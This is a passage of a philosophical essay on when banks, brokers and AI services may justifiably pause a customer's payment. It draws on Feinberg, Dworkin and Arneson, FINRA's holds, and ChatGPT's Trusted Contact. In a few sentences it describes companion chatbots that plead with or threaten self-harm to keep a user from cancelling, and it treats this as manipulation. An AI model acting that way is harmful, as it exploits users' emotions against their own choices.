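Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, developed these exceptions into a general test. In a 1971 essay that forms part of *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Ignorance, excitement, alcohol and pressure all make a choice less voluntary. If a police officer sees a man about to chop off his own hand, the officer may use force to stop him, because hardly anyone would freely choose to do that. A tribunal should then decide whether the choice is really his by finding out whether he is calm, competent and free. If he is, and he still wants to go ahead, Feinberg says the state must let him, even if the choice is unwise. A bank hold works in much the same way, but normally no tribunal is involved.

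### When a choice is not fully one's own

The first premise is easiest to defend when someone has lied. Feinberg points out that a person who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat poison. Similarly, a woman who wires $49,500 to a "safe account" has not chosen to give it to a thief.

Manipulation without lies is a harder case. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In one of its examples, a martini lover knows she shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, the choice is still hers, because she could see that they were tempting her. If her friends instead want her to stay sober, and secretly arrange for her to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she doesn't drink, they have manipulated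 her, even though she already thought it best not to drink.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to a paper by three other researchers, Michael Klenk and a co-author argue that someone can be manipulated and fully autonomous at once. They describe Cordula, who uses an app that prompts her to question her habits and other people's expectations. She stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, yet the app seems to have too much power over her life. Klenk and his co-author conclude that researchers need evidence before claiming that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

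The example isn't decisive, because Cordula knew what the app was for, so perhaps it didn't manipulate her at all. But philosophers also disagree about more ordinary cases. Nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the target can see what is happening, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Susser and colleagues don't count such open pressure as manipulation. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave is therefore manipulative by one definition but not the other.

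Banks and AI companies can't wait for philosophers to settle this, but they could rely on a narrower premise, that a choice is not fully someone's own if another person has created a false belief that is essential to it. This covers nearly every scam but leaves out most flattery, persistence and emotional appeals. In those cases, a firm should want further evidence, such as signs of panic or confusion, before interrupting.

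A careless or deluded choice may still deserve respect. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, gives the example of a man who races his car on a foggy road and is proud of being impulsive. His choice is careless but true to his character. Arneson also points out that a country keeps its right to run its own affairs even when its policies rest on delusions, and asks why people should be different.

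This is a good argument for leaving daredevils alone, but it is much weaker when the person is acting on a delusion that someone else planted. If enemy agents had fed a government false reports of a famine, a supplier who delayed the government's grain order by a day to warn it that the reports were false would hardly be violating its sovereignty.

Stopping a fraud also doesn't need to be paternalistic, because the scammer is harming someone else, and even Mill lets society act against fraud. But banks act on suspicion, so they also delay payments by people who aren't being defrauded. Justifying those delays requires the other three premises.

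### Whether a pause overrides the person's will

Feinberg allows temporary intervention when it is necessary to find out whether a choice is voluntary. But he also defends a strict view of personal sovereignty. Malm (2005) quotes him as calling it "an all or nothing concept", which protects a competent person's voluntary choices about their own affairs however trivial the matter. On this view, a bank wrongs an honest customer if it delays her payment by even an hour.

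The bank can reply that it doesn't yet know whether her choice is voluntary. That may excuse the bank, but she still wanted to pay today and couldn't, so in her case the second premise is, strictly speaking, false.

One of two better ways to defend the pause is to deny that small and large intrusions are equally wrong. As Arneson notes, the right not to be robbed covers a spare shirt button, but losing the button matters very little. He thinks it is fanatical to uphold a right when a slight intrusion would prevent enormous harm.

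Interrupting someone's choice can also be justified if people would agree to it in advance. Dworkin argues that reasonable people know they can be frightened or irrational, so they would accept some limits on themselves as a kind of insurance. They would have most reason to do so for decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse. He suggests a compulsory waiting period before suicide, and imagines a board that would have to talk to the person but couldn't forbid the suicide. Wiring one's life savings to a stranger has all three features, whereas buying shoes with a credit card has none.

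These defences work only if the pause is short and somebody uses it to check. A two-day hold overrides the will of a house buyer whose deposit is due tomorrow. Repeatedly extending a hold until the customer gives up also overrides the customer's will.

### How sure an intermediary needs to be

Manipulation is hard to prove because nobody else can see how a person reached a decision. Susser and colleagues suggest looking at the persuader's methods instead. An investigator can ask whether the persuader tried to hide the influence, exploited a weakness or targeted a particular person. This works well for an AI company or auditor that can read a chatbot's instructions, but a bank rarely sees the persuader's methods. If a company's chatbot is manipulating its users, the obvious first step is to change the chatbot rather than restrict the users.

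Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. Adapting a maxim from criminal law, he says it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this makes wrongly restricting someone at least twice as bad as failing to prevent someone's ruin, so an authority should intervene only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be right.

Few bank checks would meet Dworkin's standard. In the earlier example of software that flagged payments, only 4 per cent of the flags were right. Even after a question and a phone call had cleared most honest customers, 60 per cent of the remaining payments were scams, just short of two-thirds. But Dworkin was writing about laws that take a choice away, and a question in an app barely limits the customer's choice. His standard suits a hold that lasts for weeks, and is a good reason to demand stronger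 evidence each time a firm extends one.

### Who bears the burden

A circuit breaker may delay many more honest customers than victims. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it restricts other people as well as those it protects, and thinks it may need a stronger justification. The insurance argument provides one if the honest customers could later become victims themselves. It is less convincing for a migrant who sends money home every month, because she faces far more false alarms than her neighbours for the same protection. Her bank should at least compensate her for losses that its mistakes cause.

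Never intervening would also be unfair. People differ widely in how well they make choices, often through no fault of their own, and Arneson argues that ignoring this makes a strict right against paternalism look more attractive than it should. A ban on pauses would suit people who seldom fall for scams and leave those who do to bear the losses. This unfairness justifies asking everyone to accept a small delay, but not locking a few people out of their savings for months.

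Dworkin also says society must use a less restrictive method if one would work, even at great expense or inconvenience. A bank therefore shouldn't hold a payment for a week because its fraud team is too small to call the customer today.

### Four people who want to go ahead

Feinberg imagines a patient, Richard Roe, asking a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a fact, and the state may back the doctor's refusal. If Roe accepts that it may harm him but says the pleasure is worth the risk, the state should normally leave the choice to him. This distinction between mistaking a fact and accepting a risk helps with harder cases.

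A woman listens to her bank explain romance scams and still wants to send $20,000 to a fiancé she has never met. She understands the warning, she says, but he is real. She may be mistaken about a fact, like Roe when he insists the drug is harmless. But a doctor knows more than Roe about drugs, while the bank may know nothing about her fiancé. If the police have linked his account to a gang, the bank can refuse the transfer simply because it shouldn't assist a crime. If it only suspects a scam, it should send the money when the pause ends.

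Suppose she says instead, "He may be lying, but I'd rather lose the money than never find out." She has accepted the risk, and only a hard paternalist would stop her for her own good. Singapore's police orders are meant for people nobody can persuade. Soft paternalism can support such an order only while the police have good evidence that someone is deceiving the person.

A lonely man pays $40 a month for an AI companion and knows he is talking to software. His sister finds this sad, but nobody has deceived him and there is nothing to check. If the companion threatens to harm itself when he tries to cancel, the remedy is to restrict the company that sells it. Mill similarly thought that adults should be free to drink, but that sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness justified special restrictions on the sellers. The man's card company could still ask him about a sudden jump in spending,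 but it shouldn't call his sister.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by someone else's. A man who wants to give $200,000, most of his savings, to a church he joined last year could be mistaken in either way. If the church says the money will feed orphans but the pastor is spending it on a yacht, the gift is a mistake by the man's own standards. If he knows where the money is going, the objection that his religion is false relies on other people's standards.

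His bank may therefore ask who controls the account and whether he knows that he can't get the money back, but not whether God wants the gift. A delay of a few days is defensible because the gift is large and irreversible, provided the bank would also delay an equally large gift to a university.

A 60-year-old man plans to put his $150,000 retirement fund into one cryptocurrency, through a lawful exchange. The idea is his own. Feinberg would judge the risk by the likelihood and size of the loss, the likelihood and value of the gain, and whether he could get the same thing more safely. The plan looks terrible on most of these counts, but a person can take an unreasonable risk voluntarily.

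The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a "weak" paternalism that allows interference when a person's chosen means are likely to defeat their own ends. This could justify stopping a speculator who wants a comfortable retirement and tries to fund it by buying a risky coin. But his mistake is a bad forecast, and if every bad forecast made a choice involuntary, only successful investors would be free to invest. His broker should warn him clearly and then place the order. A pause would be justified if a woman he met online three weeks ago had suggested the coin, even though the order would look the same.

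### Age limits and individual assessment

An age limit is easy to apply, and staff don't have to judge a customer's mental capacity. But FINRA's current rule for brokers protects a sharp 66-year-old and not a gullible younger customer. Bill Singer, a lawyer who has represented both securities firms and defrauded investors, objects in his *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) that older people shouldn't have to give up autonomy because of their age.

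Assessing each person individually could be worse, even though it sounds fairer. A memory test at a bank counter would humiliate the customer, and the clerk wouldn't be qualified to give it. It would also test the wrong thing, since someone with an excellent memory can still fall for a romance scam.

It is better to assess the payment and the story behind it, whatever the customer's age. FINRA's proposed "speed bump" would allow this because it covers all adults.

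### Supported decision-making

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, also favours treating adults alike. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to make legally recognised decisions, on an equal basis with others. It also gives them the right to control their own financial affairs. Governments must provide the support people need to exercise these rights. Britain has ratified the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

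In supported decision-making, a person gets help with a decision but still makes it. A man with a learning disability might bring a friend to the bank to explain a loan in simple words. Unlike a guardian, the friend can't sign for him. Texas passed a law recognising such arrangements in 2015.

The committee that monitors the convention went further in 2014, saying that governments should replace systems in which someone else decides, and shouldn't deny legal capacity to people who do badly on tests of decision-making. Australia, for one, had declared on ratification that it understood the convention to allow substitute decisions as a last resort.

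This challenges part of the case for soft paternalism. Szerletics's *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* describes the usual reading of Mill, which permits paternalism towards people who can't make informed decisions. The committee rejects the idea that such people lose their right to decide. On its view, a bank shouldn't dismiss a woman's instruction because she has dementia. The bank can still pause the payment if someone seems to have lied to her, as it would for any other customer.

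The committee accepts that people need protection from undue influence, but says that protection must respect their right to take risks and make mistakes. A hold fits this approach if staff use the time to explain the payment simply, check the payee and bring in a helper the customer has chosen. They also need to make sure the helper isn't the one exploiting the customer.

Under the convention, safeguards on the exercise of legal capacity should be proportionate, last as short a time as possible and be reviewed regularly by an independent authority. If a broker places a long hold because of a customer's impairment, and only the broker reviews it, the hold doesn't meet that standard.

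### Choosing a pause in advance

People can also ask for a pause themselves. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the men were right to obey the first order, because Odysseus had foreseen that he would change his mind and wanted protection from it.

A bank customer could do something similar. Suppose a woman of 60 tells her bank to hold any transfer over $10,000 to a new payee for five days and to call her daughter. At 70 she meets a man online and wants to send him $30,000 immediately. She says the old instruction no longer reflects what she wants.

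Her case is harder than Odysseus's because his men knew the song was dangerous and would soon be over. The woman may have fallen for a scammer or found a good husband, and her bank can't tell which from the instruction she gave ten years ago.

Someone who changes their mind about a self-imposed hold should always be able to lift it, but only after a delay, as with the spending limits planned for European banks. Dworkin quotes two arguments from Mill that support keeping such holds reversible. Mill warned that people are poor judges when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future. He also argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because this would give up all future freedom in one act.

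A sensible rule would make cancelling a hold take as long as the hold itself. If the woman cancels her five-day hold on Monday, it ends on Saturday, so her earlier decision to set it up can never delay her for more than five days.

Firms sometimes defend an intervention by saying the customer will be grateful later. Dworkin describes parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see the point of them, but this reasoning is risky when applied to adults. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, that expected regret doesn't make their present choice involuntary.

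Later regret is good evidence that a pause would have served a person's own aims when it comes from discovering a lie, but not when it comes from a change in values. A scam victim regrets paying because she learns that her fiancé never existed, which was already true when she paid. An older smoker who regrets starting may have learned nothing new and simply care more about health and less about style than he once did. Similarly, a convert who gives money to his church and later loses his faith can't blame the bank for sending the gift.

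### Locked out of their own money

Singer supports protecting older investors but calls the lack of a fast, independent review the central flaw in FINRA's January 2026 proposals. He imagines a broker freezing an older customer's account over signs of cognitive decline. The customer denies any impairment, produces medical evidence and says the freeze is causing her financial and emotional harm. The firm that froze the account also judges her objection, and it may treat her protests as further proof that she is confused.

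FINRA's August version doesn't give the customer a hearing either. She could go to court, although this is slow and expensive.

Singer proposes that firms explain a hold in writing within about three business days. If the customer disputes it, a neutral reviewer would have to start within five business days and decide within ten. Firms would also report how many holds they imposed, how long these lasted and how many proved unfounded. These figures would provide much of the missing public information about holds.

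A decision within ten business days is quick for a hold that could last 145. But the proposed speed bump lasts at most ten business days, so a customer who disputed one on the first day might get her decision just as it expired. Short holds need a review within a day or two.

Singer also wants firms to release the money by default if credible evidence, such as a medical certificate or coherent instructions from the customer, contradicts their suspicion. This makes sense when the firm suspects dementia, but it would be a mistake when the firm suspects a scam, because a doctor can't certify that a fiancé is real and a well-coached victim may give coherent instructions. In a suspected scam, the reviewer would need evidence about the payee.

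The American Securities Association suggested partial holds, limited trading restrictions or closer monitoring instead of months-long freezes, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). With a partial hold, a broker could stop a suspicious $180,000 transfer and still let the customer withdraw $4,000 a month to live on.

### Six conditions for a fair pause

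The argument and the objections to it suggest six conditions:

- **Advance choice.** Firms should ask all adults, while they are calm, what delay they want and whom to call. This is the best answer to the complaint that a pause overrides their will.
- **Short default.** Customers who haven't chosen should face a hold of no more than about three business days, unless the firm finds stronger evidence. That is normally long enough to speak to them and to one other person.
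- **Stated reasons.** Staff should say honestly that they have paused the payment and why. An employee who pretends the computer is down while he calls the customer's daughter is using hidden influence himself, like the friends who posted the articles about alcohol. If a scammer may be listening, staff can save the details until the customer is alone.
- **Quick appeal.** Someone outside the firm should be able to release the money, on the same day if the customer has a real deadline.
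- **Least disclosure.** A relative or reviewer should learn only what they need to help.
- **Expiry.** The pause should end automatically unless new evidence justifies an extension.

The table tests two existing designs, FINRA's longer hold with the proposed extensions and ChatGPT's Trusted Contact.

| Condition | FINRA's Rule 2165, with proposed extensions | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
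| Advance choice | No, although customers can name a contact | Yes, the user and the contact both agree |
| Short default | No, the first hold can last 15 business days | Yes, it pauses nothing, and OpenAI aims to review cases within an hour |
| Stated reasons | Yes, within two business days | Mostly, ChatGPT warns the user before the review |
| Quick appeal | No, the customer needs an agency or a court | No, OpenAI describes no appeal before the alert |
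| Least disclosure | Partly, the firm decides how much to tell the contact | Mostly, the contact sees no chat details, but reviewers read the conversation |
| Expiry | Partly, it can last 145 business days if an agency doesn't reply | Partly, each alert is a single message, but monitoring continues until someone ends the arrangement |

The broker's hold would pass if its first period were shorter, an outsider reviewed it, and silence alone could not extend it. ChatGPT's feature does better, partly because it intervenes less.

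To guard against scams, a personal AI agent could delay some payments. During setup, the user might tell it to wait two days before sending more than $2,000 to anyone he has never met. When he later orders such a payment, the agent would remind him of this instruction and explain what looks suspicious. It would alert his chosen contact only if he had agreed to that in advance, and it would send the money after two days if he still wanted to pay.

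This would meet every condition except the quick appeal, because the company that runs the agent would be reviewing its own decision. That matters less than it does for a broker, because the user can ignore the agent and pay through his bank. A broker that holds someone's life savings can stop the payment more reliably, so it owes the customer a faster and more independent hearing.
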